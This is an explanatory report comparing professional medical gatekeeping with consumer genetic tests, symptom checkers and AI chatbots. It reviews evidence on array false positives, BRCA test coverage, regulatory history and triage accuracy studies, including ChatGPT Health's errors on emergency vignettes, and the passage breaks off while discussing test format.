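# What happens when AI advice replaces professional gatekeepers: evidence from consumer genetic tests and symptom checkers

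## What professional gatekeepers do and which tools go around them

In most health systems, a person who wants a medical test, a diagnosis or a specialist's opinion must first see a gatekeeper, meaning a doctor, nurse, genetic counsellor or other clinician who controls access to tests, diagnoses, treatment or the interpretation of results. Since the 1990s, companies and health services have offered some of the same answers directly to the public. A consumer (or direct-to-consumer) genetic test is one that the customer buys and receives without a health professional ordering it. A symptom checker is a website or app that asks structured questions about symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. More recently, people have begun to put their health questions to AI assistants, which are chatbots built on large language models.

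Many people used the older tools before AI assistants existed. By 2018, more than 26 million people had given their DNA to commercial databases, according to *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing FAQ*, a guide for clinicians from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). What happened to users of the older tools is some of the best evidence available on what people gain and lose when a professional is no longer involved.

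### The jobs of a gatekeeper

Doctors usually use "gatekeeping" in a narrow sense. Greenfield, Foley and Majeed (2016), in *Rethinking primary care's gatekeeper role*, define it as the part general practitioners (GPs) play in authorising access to specialists, hospitals and diagnostic tests. Whitaker (2016), a GP, called the term "a disaster" in *GPs are much more than gatekeepers*, objecting that it reduces the doctor to someone lifting a barrier and makes people wonder whether a nurse or a computer algorithm could do it just as well. Authorising access is one of several jobs GPs do, and a tool can take over one of them and leave the rest undone.

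Gatekeepers' jobs are clearest in genetics clinics. In the traditional pathway described in *BRCA genetic testing and counseling in breast cancer*, a doctor refers the patient, a genetics professional explains the test and obtains consent, the clinic takes a sample and returns the result, and anyone who tests positive gets support afterwards.

Professional gatekeepers first decide who should have the test. This matters because the same result can mean different things in different people. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* (Horton, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a variant in the gene *HNF4A*. In a study of people with a genetic form of diabetes, up to 75% of carriers had developed diabetes by age 40. Among carriers in UK Biobank, a large research database whose volunteers were not selected for having diabetes, the figure was 10%. To know which figure applies, someone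 has to ask for facts that the patient may not think to mention, such as what a grandmother died of.

Somebody then has to interpret the result. Horton and colleagues describe a British health secretary who said a genetic test might have saved his life after it put his risk of prostate cancer by age 75 at 15%. The average man's lifetime risk is 18%. He had compared his risk with zero instead of with the average, a mistake that a counsellor would expect and prevent.

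A gatekeeper can also catch and correct errors before a person acts on them. In a fictitious case that Horton and colleagues built from real referrals, a woman called Aoife sends the data from an ancestry test to an online service, which reports a dangerous variant in *BRCA1*. (Harmful variants in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* strongly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.) Her GP refers her to a surgeon, who books an operation. A genetics service then repeats the test and finds that she never had the variant. Two doctors had passed the error along, so involving a professional doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the result again.

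The remaining jobs are delivering bad news, following up, and refusing tests or referrals. Following up includes reaching relatives who may carry the same variant. Refusing is the job patients like least. Some refusals are legitimate, such as when a test would give the patient no information, but others may serve the health system more than the patient. Greenfield and colleagues point out that GPs act for both, and cite press coverage of payments to British GPs for referring fewer patients, including patients with suspected cancer.

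### What gatekeeping costs

The most visible drawback of gatekeeping is the wait. In Ontario, referrals to genetics clinics about cancer nearly tripled between 2007 and 2016, while the number of genetic counsellors serving those patients grew by 26% and the number of clinic physicians fell. The average wait for a non-urgent referral was 183 days, according to *Workforce Implications of Increased Referrals to Hereditary Cancer Services in Canada*. *Genetic services survey* reports waits of up to two years in the Republic of Ireland, where five full-time clinical geneticists served five million people. Some patients are seen much sooner. *Pediatric genetic counselor use and perception of various clinic models* cites a 2017 survey of American genetic counsellors in which 54% of those working with children had waits of more than two months, but prenatal counsellors scheduled 55% of their patients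 within a week.

Gatekeeping also does less visible harm to people who are never offered a test. Clinics have traditionally offered *BRCA* testing to people whose age or family history makes a variant likely. To see how many carriers such rules miss, Swedish researchers sequenced the two genes in 5,099 patients with breast cancer, whether or not they had qualified for a test. *Prevalence of BRCA1 and BRCA2 pathogenic variants* reports that they found 92 carriers. Routine care had identified 35 of them, although all 92 were already under a doctor's care. *Trends in the Utilization of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Testing* cites two studies that tested Ashkenazi Jewish women, who carry these variants more often than most, regardless of family history. In those studies, 51% and 60% of carriers would not have qualified for a test. Across the population, *Screening Familial Risk for Hereditary Breast and Ovarian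 Cancer* estimates that up to 80% of people with a harmful *BRCA* variant do not know they have it.

Health systems adopted gatekeeping largely to save money, and on balance it seems to do so, though the evidence is mixed. A review of 25 studies by Sripa and four colleagues (2019) linked gatekeeping to lower spending and less use of specialists. In the one randomised trial in the review, patients who needed a gatekeeper's approval cut their specialist visits by 0.57 a year more than patients with direct access did. But one comparison of two American insurance plans found total medical costs 29% higher in the plan with gatekeepers, and Greenfield and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of national income that countries with and without gatekeeping spend on health.

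The evidence on health in the same review is mixed. Women in gatekeeper plans were more likely to be screened for cancer (77% against 71% for mammography in one study). But in a comparison of 19 European countries, one-year cancer survival was 67.8% with gatekeeping and 73.4% without. This is weak evidence about gatekeeping itself, because the countries differ in many other ways. Sripa and colleagues also cite two studies in which primary care doctors made the right diagnosis only 31% and 43.6% of the time. The patients had suspected hand conditions or were on their way to surgical admission, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary consultations, but they show that the professionals a tool replaces also make mistakes.

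When a large American group practice stopped requiring referrals, specialist visits did not surge as some had feared. They went from 29.0% of adults' visits to 29.6%, a difference well within chance. All this evidence concerns access to specialist care, whereas consumer tests, symptom checkers and AI assistants mostly bypass professionals' control over information. Their users usually still need a doctor for a prescription or an operation.

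### How a consumer genetic test works

The customer spits into a tube and posts it to the company. A laboratory extracts DNA from the saliva and washes it over a genotyping array, a chip carrying probes for sites in the genome that the manufacturer chose. Most of these sites are single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. The chip reads roughly 100,000 to a million of the genome's about three billion letters. It does not read whole genes, so the results don't show harmful variants at sites without a probe.

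Arrays detect common variants well and very rare ones badly. The software identifies which variant a person has by comparing the brightness of the signal at each site with the signals from many other people. The signals form a clear cluster when thousands of people carry a variant, but when almost nobody does, there is no cluster and the software can mistake noise for the variant.

The company uses these readings to write an online report, which covers far fewer sites than the chip. Some reports concern single variants with a known effect, such as the ε4 form of the *APOE* gene, which raises the risk of late-onset Alzheimer's disease. Carrier reports show whether would-be parents could pass on a condition that appears only in children who inherit two faulty copies of a gene. Polygenic scores combine the tiny effects of many common variants into a broad category of risk.

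Some companies also let customers download their raw data, an unvalidated file of genotype readings. The file includes false readings and sites that the company never checked for medical use. Other websites interpret it by looking up each reading in public databases, whose entries may be out of date. Aoife reached a surgeon this way.

### From the first sellers to the 2017 authorisation

The online market began in autumn 2007, when 23andMe in California and deCODE Genetics in Iceland started selling genome-wide risk estimates. Navigenics joined them within weeks and Pathway Genomics in 2009, as Lucivero and Prainsack (2015) recount in *The lifestylisation of healthcare*. In 2008 the health departments of New York and California warned 23andMe and Navigenics against selling tests without a licence. The companies answered that they meant to educate and entertain their customers, not to give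 medical information. They also arranged for licensed physicians to "order" the tests.

Two years later, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, posed as customers. For *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Tests* (2010), they bought ten tests from each of four companies, at $299 to $999 a test, and sent in DNA from five donors. The companies told a 48-year-old donor that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average or above average, depending on the company. Three of the companies offered follow-up consultations, but none provided the expert advice it had promised. GAO did not present this as a scientific study, but it showed what any customer could have experienced.

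On 22 November 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its test. According to the agency's *Warning Letter* (2013), a product sold to diagnose or prevent disease is legally a medical device, and 23andMe was advertising reports on 254 diseases and conditions without authorisation. The FDA feared that a false positive for *BRCA* could lead a woman to have preventive surgery, and that a false negative could leave a real risk unrecognised. It also feared that a customer with a wrong result about warfarin, a blood thinner, might change the dose on their own and suffer a clot or a bleed. The FDA cited no customer who had been harmed in these ways. It complained that after more than 14 meetings and calls it still had no assurance that the company had validated the test.

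The company stopped giving health reports to new customers but kept selling ancestry tests and letting people download their raw data. According to Lucivero and Prainsack, services that turned this data into health information appeared almost immediately. One of them, Promethease, charged $5 (*Consumer use and response to online third‐party raw DNA interpretation services*). So one effect of the order was to send curious customers to services that were even less well validated.

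23andMe returned in October 2015 with carrier reports after, by its own account, almost two years of work with regulators and others. On 6 April 2017, the FDA authorised the first consumer reports on a person's own risk of disease, covering ten conditions: late-onset Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, coeliac disease, hereditary haemochromatosis (iron overload), hereditary thrombophilia (a tendency to clot), alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, Gaucher disease type 1, factor XI deficiency, G6PD deficiency and early-onset primary dystonia. According to Brennan (2017), in *FDA Approves First DTC Tests Evaluating Genetic Risk Information*, the agency relied on published studies linking the variants to the conditions, evidence that the test read the variants correctly, and a user study in which people understood more than 90% of the information in the reports. The agency also warned customers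 not to use the results for diagnosis or treatment. A report on three *BRCA* variants followed in 2018, and the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* gives the same kind of warning about it.

### Symptom checkers and AI assistants

Most symptom checkers use branching rules, probabilities or both. With branching rules, each answer determines the next question, and certain answers that suggest danger end the session with advice to call an ambulance. A checker that uses probabilities starts from how common each condition is and adjusts its estimates after every answer.

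Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of people who report a cough have a cold and 5% have pneumonia. The checker asks about breathlessness at rest, which 60% of people with pneumonia have and 5% of people with a cold. If the user answers yes, multiplying each condition's starting probability by its rate of breathlessness gives 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 for pneumonia and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for a cold. The chance of pneumonia rises from 5% to 0.030 ÷ (0.030 + 0.0475), or about 39%. A cold is still first on the list of causes, but the triage level (how urgently to seek care, and from whom) should be high, because a 39% chance of pneumonia in a breathless person is too high to manage at home. A checker can therefore list the causes correctly and still give the wrong triage advice, or the reverse.

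An AI assistant has no such pathway. The user types whatever seems relevant, and the language model composes a reply from patterns it learned in training. It can take in details that a menu leaves out and explain a laboratory report or genetic result, and the user can question the answer. But no rule makes it ask about breathlessness before it gives advice. Patients often leave out facts they don't know are important, and Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, written after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, considers getting chatbots to ask better questions the main thing to fix. Small changes in how people phrased a question to a chatbot also often changed the advice a great deal, whereas a rule-based checker gives the same advice whenever the user ticks the same boxes.

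### Removed, optional or later

NHGRI separates genetic tests that involve no professional from "provider-mediated" ones. In a provider-mediated test, a clinician approves the order, possibly without ever speaking to the customer, and the customer can choose whether to talk to someone about the result. When that conversation is optional, perhaps few people have it. The Screen Project in Canada let any adult order a *BRCA* test by post and tested 1,269 women in two years. Genetic counselling was optional for those with a negative result, and 5% of them had it.

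Professional gatekeeping can also move from before the test to after it. When a consumer test reports a *BRCA* variant, the usual advice is to confirm it in a clinical laboratory before anyone acts on it, so a professional is still involved before treatment. But in 2020 the FDA allowed one company's report on a single gene to inform the prescribing of two drugs, clopidogrel and citalopram, without a confirmatory test.

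A professional check that comes after the tool's advice works much better for false alarms than for false reassurance, which is a wrong or incomplete all-clear that lowers a person's guard. If a symptom checker wrongly sends someone to hospital, a doctor there can correct the mistake. But someone wrongly told to stay at home may not see any professional, and neither may a customer whose genetic test gave an incomplete all-clear.

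### Four outcomes, and how to count errors

Studies of these tools have looked mainly at four outcomes: errors, understanding (whether users grasp what a result means), anxiety, and care-seeking (whether they then see doctors more or less, or at the wrong time). There is less evidence than the size of the market would suggest. *Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* (Covolo, Rubinelli and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 118 articles. Excluding case reports, only nine of the studies had examined people who had bought a test, and many of the others asked volunteers to imagine a result.

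Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test finds. Horton and colleagues estimate that the 23andMe *BRCA* report, which checks three variants out of thousands, would miss about 80% of carriers in the general population. Its sensitivity there is therefore about 20%, even if it reads all three variants perfectly. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears. If 1,000 people lack a variant and the test wrongly flags 10 of them, its specificity is 99%.

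Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are true, and it can be very low even when specificity is very high. If an array tested a million people, 10 of whom carried a rare variant, it might flag all 10 and, by mistake, 240 others. Its specificity would be 99.98%, but only 10 of its 250 positive results would be true, a positive predictive value of 4%. In UK Biobank, researchers likewise found that 96% of the very rare disease-causing *BRCA* variants that arrays reported were false positives.

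To assess triage, researchers compare a tool's advice with a reference standard, often the agreed view of several doctors on a vignette (a short written case). Under-triage is advice less urgent than the standard, such as telling a person with a heart attack to book a GP appointment for next week. Over-triage is advice more urgent than the standard, such as sending a person with a cold to the emergency department. Studies need to report both, because a tool that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage anyone.

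## Consumer genetic results checked in the laboratory

A clinical laboratory can check a consumer genetic result by sequencing the gene, which means reading it letter by letter instead of probing chosen sites. *False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018) reviews cases in which clinicians requested this check from Ambry Genetics, an American laboratory that sells it. The researchers, who all worked at Ambry, searched its records from 2014 to 2016 and found 49 patients whose raw data from a consumer test contained a worrying variant. Of the 43 findings they compared with sequencing, 17 (40%) were false positives, meaning that the patient did not have the variant.

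Whether sequencing confirmed a finding depended heavily on the variant. Thirteen findings concerned three "founder" variants in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* that are relatively common among Ashkenazi Jews, many of whom descend from the same few carriers. Sequencing confirmed all 13. Of the other 12 *BRCA* findings, the variant was absent in eight and present but harmless in four.

In those four cases the test had read the DNA correctly, but the label was wrong. Altogether, the raw data or an interpretation website labeled eight different variants "increased risk", but Ambry classed seven as benign and one as uncertain. One of the seven, in *BRCA2*, has a frequency of about 24% in the general population, which is far too common for it to cause a rare disease. Another patient, whose doctor was investigating a possible connective-tissue disorder, brought in a website's report of five "mutations" in two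 genes. The patient didn't have one of the five, which would have been harmless anyway. The other four were in stretches of DNA with no proven link to disease.

Only 21 of the 43 findings were variants that the patient really had and that Ambry considered pathogenic (known to cause a disease or raise the risk of it).

### What the 40% figure means

Other authors have quoted the 40% as if it described consumer tests in general. *Next-generation nephrology*, a review for kidney specialists, gives it as the share of results that are false positives. But everyone in Ambry's sample had received an alarming result and taken it to a professional who thought it worth re-testing. The sample left out customers who had no alarming results or ignored the ones they had. The study therefore can't show how many customers get a false alarm, or what share of a test's readings are wrong. That share is far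 smaller than 40%, because a raw data file holds hundreds of thousands of readings and most are of common variants, which arrays read well.

The share of false positives also depends on who the patients were. About 31% of Ambry's patients were Ashkenazi Jewish, and many of the variants that sequencing confirmed were founder variants. With fewer such patients, the share would probably have been higher.

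A larger set of re-tests shows the same pattern. *Retrospective Cohort Study on the Limitations of Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Screening* (Desai, Barrows and colleagues, 2023) covers 287 people who took a positive consumer result to Invitae, another clinical laboratory, where some of the authors worked. Of the 154 people whose result was a founder *BRCA* variant, one had a false positive. Of the 78 with some other *BRCA* variant, 70 had one, although the study counted variants of uncertain significance as false. Over all 287 people, the share was 38%, close to Ambry's, but this average is of little use to any one customer because the false-positive rate depended so heavily on which variant was reported.

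### Why a second website doesn't help

In 217 of those 287 cases, people had put their raw data through a third-party interpretation service. According to Tandy-Connor and colleagues, these services typically don't weigh the evidence when laboratories disagree about a variant, even where a public database records the disagreement. They also assume that every reading in the raw data is correct.

Some users may compare services to guard against errors. In *Consumer use and response to online third‐party raw DNA interpretation services*, a survey of 321 users recruited through social media, 73% had used more than one. A second service might have a more recent label for a variant. But it starts from the same raw data file, so it will repeat any false reading, and the user may take the agreement as confirmation.

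*False Alarms in Consumer Genomics Add to Public Fear* reports false readings of this kind in genes linked to serious conditions in all five people whose data the researchers checked. Five people are too few to estimate a rate, which would require a large group not selected for having worrying results.

### A worked example from UK Biobank

Weedon, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants*, had such a group. They compared array readings with sequencing in 49,908 UK Biobank volunteers, looking in particular at 1,139 pathogenic *BRCA* variants for which the arrays had probes. The published counts, which leave out 15 people, come to this:

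| | Sequencing finds a variant | Sequencing finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array reports a variant | 37 | 852 | 889 |
| Array reports none | 70 | 48,934 | 49,004 |
| Total | 107 | 49,786 | 49,893 |

The arrays flagged 889 people, and 37 of them had the variant, a positive predictive value of 4.2%. Sequencing found 107 carriers, so the sensitivity is 37 ÷ 107, or 34.6%. The arrays missed the other 70 carriers despite having probes for their variants.

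Specificity looks much better, at 98.3% (48,934 of 49,786). But the arrays still wrongly reported a variant in 1.7% of the people without one, and only about 0.2% of the volunteers had one. Even if the arrays had found every carrier, false positives would have outnumbered true positives by about eight to one.

The same error rates would matter much less for a common condition. Suppose 1,000 people in a group of 10,000 carried a variant. With a sensitivity of 34.6%, the test would find 346 of them, and with a specificity of 98.3%, it would wrongly flag 153 of the other 9,000. About 69% of its positive results would be true. In UK Biobank, the test would need a specificity above 99.9% for half of its positive results to be true, if it still found the same 37 carriers.

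Arrays also read rare variants less accurately. In UK Biobank, about 99% of positive readings were correct for variants with a frequency above 1%. For variants with a frequency below 0.001%, sequencing confirmed about 16% of positive readings from the array used for most volunteers.

Weedon and colleagues also checked the array results against cancer registries. Volunteers with a pathogenic *BRCA* variant confirmed by sequencing had about four times the usual odds of a *BRCA*-related cancer. Those whom the arrays had flagged had 1.31 times the usual odds, a difference that could be due to chance. For this group as a whole, the array result was almost useless as an indicator of cancer risk.

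### How far the example applies to customers

These were research arrays, and one of them, used for only 4,037 of the volunteers, produced 695 of the 852 false positives. On the main array the positive predictive value was 16.9%, so about five in six positive results were false, compared with 24 in 25 across both arrays. The software also caused some of the errors, and *Novel genotyping algorithms for rare variants significantly improve the accuracy* describes better methods for reading the same arrays.

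Consumer companies also don't report everything their arrays pick up. Weedon and colleagues acknowledge that many of these companies run extra quality checks on the variants in their official reports and confirm important ones by sequencing. The 4.2% is therefore a poor estimate for official reports and is more relevant to raw data, which usually hasn't gone through those checks.

Weedon and colleagues also examined data from 21 consumers who had published both their 23andMe raw data and their genome sequence. Twenty of them had at least one false positive for a rare pathogenic variant. All 47 of the rare pathogenic single-letter variants in the 23andMe files were false positives. There is no obvious reason why an array would read these people's DNA less accurately than anyone else's, although people who publish their genomes are unusual.

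### What a correct negative leaves out

A test that reads every site correctly can also mislead a customer who takes a negative result on a few variants as a general all-clear. The *BRCA* report that the FDA authorised in 2018 covered only the three founder variants. Fortune (2018) quoted an FDA official, Donald St. Pierre, as saying that the test does not detect most of the *BRCA* mutations that raise a person's risk.

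Desai and colleagues measured how many pathogenic *BRCA* variants the test would miss, using full sequencing results from 348,692 people with breast or ovarian cancer. The three variants made up 89.9% of pathogenic *BRCA* variants in people who gave Ashkenazi Jewish as their only ancestry, and 69.6% in those with partly Ashkenazi ancestry. In every other group they made up less than 10%. So the test is a fairly good screen for *BRCA* variants in Ashkenazi customers but a very poor one for nearly everybody else.

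The study's second group resembles consumer-test buyers more closely than the cancer patients do. It consisted of 7,636 apparently healthy people who had chosen to be tested through a wellness clinic or executive health programme and who reported no family history of cancer. Sixty-four had a pathogenic *BRCA* variant, and the three-variant test would have found 19 of them.

It would have missed even more variants in other genes. Among 5,792 of these healthy people who had a wider test, 12 had a founder variant, 60 had a pathogenic variant in one of seven genes that strongly raise the risk of breast cancer, and 195 had one in any of 41 cancer genes. Comparing the 12 with the 60 is fairer than comparing them with the 195, because the 41 genes include some with smaller effects.

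A negative result may lower a woman's chance of carrying a pathogenic *BRCA* variant only slightly. Suppose a woman has no Ashkenazi ancestry, but her relatives' cancers give her a 10% chance of being a carrier. Among 100 such women, 10 would be carriers. If the three variants tested account for a tenth of the pathogenic variants in women like her, the test would detect one carrier and give the other 99 women a negative result. Nine of those 99 would be carriers, so a negative result would lower her chance from 10% to 9.1%.

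Full sequencing would bring that chance close to zero, but it would not remove her risk of cancer. Family history affects breast cancer risk whether or not a woman tests positive for a *BRCA* variant, according to Cedars-Sinai's *Family History Increases Cancer Risk in BRCA-Tested Patients*.

### Larger panels and sequencing

Consumer *BRCA* testing has since expanded. The FDA (2023) announced that it had cleared an updated 23andMe report covering 44 variants, up from three. The company had compared its readings of the new variants with sequencing, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records one error, a missed carrier. Some variants had very few carriers to test, only four in one case, so the accuracy for those is uncertain. Even so, this record is much better than that of raw data, and it shows that an array can read selected rare variants well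 when a company validates each one.

The gain in coverage varies by ancestry. In the table, the figures for three variants come from Desai and colleagues, who studied people with cancer and used self-reported ancestry. The figures for 44 variants are FDA estimates.

| Ancestry | Share of pathogenic *BRCA* variants covered by 3 variants | Share covered by 44 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 89.9% | more than 90% |
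| African American | under 10% | about 30–40% |
| European | under 10% | about 30–40% |
| Hispanic or Latino | under 10% | about 30–40% |
| East Asian | under 10% (all Asian groups) | about 5–25% |
| South Asian | under 10% (all Asian groups) | up to 35% |

For the woman with a 10% chance of carrying a variant, a negative result on a test with 35% coverage would lower that chance to 6.7%, so she could still carry one. 23andMe's *Do You Speak BRCA?* tells customers that the report leaves out more than 4,000 other variants known to raise the risk of cancer.

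The larger panel may also identify some carriers who do not qualify for testing under clinics' rules. 23andMe (2023) reports that more than 20,000 customers carry one of the 44 variants.

Sequencing does not need a fixed list of variants. *Elective genomic screening* describes a Spanish check-up clinic that sequenced the genomes of 400 clients and found 34 different variants worth reporting. Four of these had not appeared in the medical literature or the databases, so no array designed around known variants would have included them. Sequencing results depend more on interpretation, however, because nobody has observed what a new variant does in other patients.

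23andMe now also sells sequencing, which it says detects 200 times more disease-causing variants than its array. Customers can buy the array test without a clinician, but a clinician must order the sequencing, and the service includes access to clinicians trained in genetics.

### Which errors a professional could catch

A customer can get a wrong answer because the test misread their DNA, someone misclassified the variant, or the customer misunderstood what the report covers. Professionals are better at catching some of these errors than others.

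A misread variant looks the same in a report as a real one. A geneticist might be suspicious of a very rare variant in a person with no family history, but only a second test can show whether it is real. In the fictitious case of Aoife, neither her GP nor her surgeon caught the error. The usual rule of confirming a result in a clinical laboratory before acting on it guards against such errors, and applying it need not depend on a doctor's judgement. Desai and colleagues suggest that companies could send positive results for confirmation automatically.

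Recognizing a misclassified variant takes specialist knowledge. A genetics professional can check how common a variant is and whether laboratories agree about it, which would have revealed errors in several of the "increased risk" labels that Ambry reviewed. But specialists can be wrong too, partly because they first learned about many variants from families with a lot of disease. *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants* (Wright, West and colleagues, 2019) examined a variant in the gene *PER3* that an earlier report had linked to a 4.2-hour shift in people's sleep. In UK Biobank, carriers slept only about eight minutes earlier than other people. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than average, which could hide some of the effect but is very unlikely to account for such a large difference.

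Risk estimates are still changing even for variants in the *BRCA* genes. In November 2026, researchers at the Mayo Clinic identified *BRCA2* variants that carry a moderate rather than high risk of breast cancer, according to OncLive's *Mayo Clinic Study Finds Some BRCA2 Gene Changes Carry Lower Breast Cancer* (2026). A professional who gave the best available advice about one of these variants a year earlier may have overstated the risk.

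Misunderstanding the scope of a report is the easiest error for a professional to correct. A GP who knows that a test covered 44 variants can ask about relatives with cancer and refer the patient for full sequencing. Old clinical tests need the same caution. Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *Have Genetic Testing For Cancer Risk Years Ago?* that experts say women who had one years ago may want to ask about testing again. But customers with a negative result from a consumer test may never see a GP about it. A company could reach more of these customers by asking about family history before selling the test and telling those with several affected relatives to get a full clinical test instead.

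## Symptom checkers and chatbots tested on written cases

Researchers mostly test symptom checkers and chatbots on written cases, called vignettes, and compare the advice with doctors' judgement of how urgent each case is. They rely on doctors' judgement because advice about symptoms can't be checked against anything as definite as the DNA that a laboratory uses to check a genetic result.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) includes a vignette about a 36-year-old with asthma. The patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, but can still speak in full sentences. Blood oxygen is 93–94%, the patient can breathe out at only 62% of their personal best rate, and carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly high. The tool must choose one of four levels: monitor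 at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The doctors chose the emergency department because this combination of results suggests the patient's breathing may soon fail.

Vignettes are cheap and put no patient at risk. Researchers can give every tool the same facts, change one detail at a time to see whether the advice changes, and test rare emergencies without waiting for them to happen.

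However, the answer key is less reliable than it looks. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 50 clinicians to rate the urgency of psychiatric vignettes. On average, two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. The three doctors who set the answers for Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed much more closely, but they used the same guidelines and all co-wrote the study.

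### The record of symptom checkers

In 2015 Semigran and colleagues tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 written cases. A third of the cases were emergencies, a third needed a doctor less urgently and a third needed only self-care. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports that the tools gave the right triage advice 57% of the time and describes them as rather risk-averse. They put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of cases. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that when the same researchers compared the tools with doctors on 43 cases, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time.

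Accuracy varied widely around these averages, both between tools and between types of case. In Semigran's study, the best tool gave the right triage advice 78% of the time and the worst 33%. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) report in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* that the tools were right in 80% of the emergencies but only 55% of the non-urgent cases.

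Wallace and colleagues reviewed ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers. Average triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, and the tools listed the right diagnosis first in 19% to 38% of cases. A single tool's accuracy also varied widely with the cases used to test it. WebMD's symptom checker listed the right diagnosis first in 53% of one set of general vignettes but in only 3% of a group of emergency patients with hepatitis C. The tools were not always cautious, either. In a study of 42 eye conditions, WebMD gave the right triage advice for 88% of the non-urgent cases but only 39% of the emergencies.

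People have a view of their own before they open a symptom checker, but these reviews treated the tool as if it made the decision alone. *Accuracy of Online Symptom-Assessment Applications, Large Language Models, and Laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2024) therefore added a comparison with people who had no medical training. Across the 19 studies it found, triage accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom checkers, from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. Because a symptom checker near the bottom of its range would mislead most of its users, while one near the top could help them a great deal, Kopka and colleagues neither recommended nor discouraged symptom checkers as a group.

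The three ranges come from different cases and scoring rules, so they don't show that language models beat laypeople by any particular margin. The studies are also not fully independent, because ten of the 19 on the review's list used Semigran's vignettes or a set derived from them. Those cases had been public since 2015, so the language models may have been trained on them. Only five studies used real patients' cases.

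*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, one of the five studies, tested both kinds of tool on symptoms that 37 emergency department patients had entered into an app. It counted advice as unsafe if it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage). The symptom checker Ada gave unsafe advice in five cases, WebMD in seven, ChatGPT running GPT-4 in eight and the older ChatGPT 3.5 in 15. So in 2023 ChatGPT was no safer than a good symptom checker, but the newer version gave unsafe advice about half as often as the older one.

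### ChatGPT Health and the 51.6% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of whom work at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it between 9 and 11 January.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios and made two vignettes from each, one with only the symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 versions, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion, such as a friend playing down the symptoms. Half the vignettes had a single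 correct triage level, and for the other half the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

On the vignettes with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the urgency scale and badly at both ends. It was right in 93% of responses about patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of those about patients who needed one within 24–48 hours. But it under-triaged emergencies in 51.6% of responses and over-triaged patients who could stay at home in 64.8%.

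The emergency figure is 33 of 64 responses. Those responses came from only four vignettes, based on two scenarios: the asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin).

| Vignette | Under-triaged responses, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 |
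| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In one of these responses, ChatGPT Health described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The 16 versions of each vignette differ only in details such as the patient's race, so they are closer to 16 repeats of one question than to 16 different emergencies. The test shows that ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave the wrong answer, by the doctors' standard, about one asthma attack, but it can't be used to estimate what share of emergencies the product misses in general.

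Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so the lower one isn't a better estimate of the true rate. The product recognised emergencies with classic signs but often under-triaged a patient who was getting worse and did not yet look desperately ill.

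When ChatGPT Health over-triaged patients who could stay at home, it mostly told them to book a routine appointment, and it sent none of them to the emergency department. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that 31 of the 83 over-triaged responses were about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, and 19 were about blood in the urine after exercise. Under the answer key, both patients could monitor themselves at home. Many people would want a doctor to look at either symptom, so advice to see one is a mild error at worst.

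The banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline appeared for four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and these four were not specifically the patients at greatest risk. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms and in none when the message also included normal blood tests.

### Does the test format produce the errors?

OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British news site for health professionals. Unlike an ordinary question, the researchers' prompt told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, choose one letter from A to D, explain its answer in at most 150 words and state its confidence as a percentage. The chatbot had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

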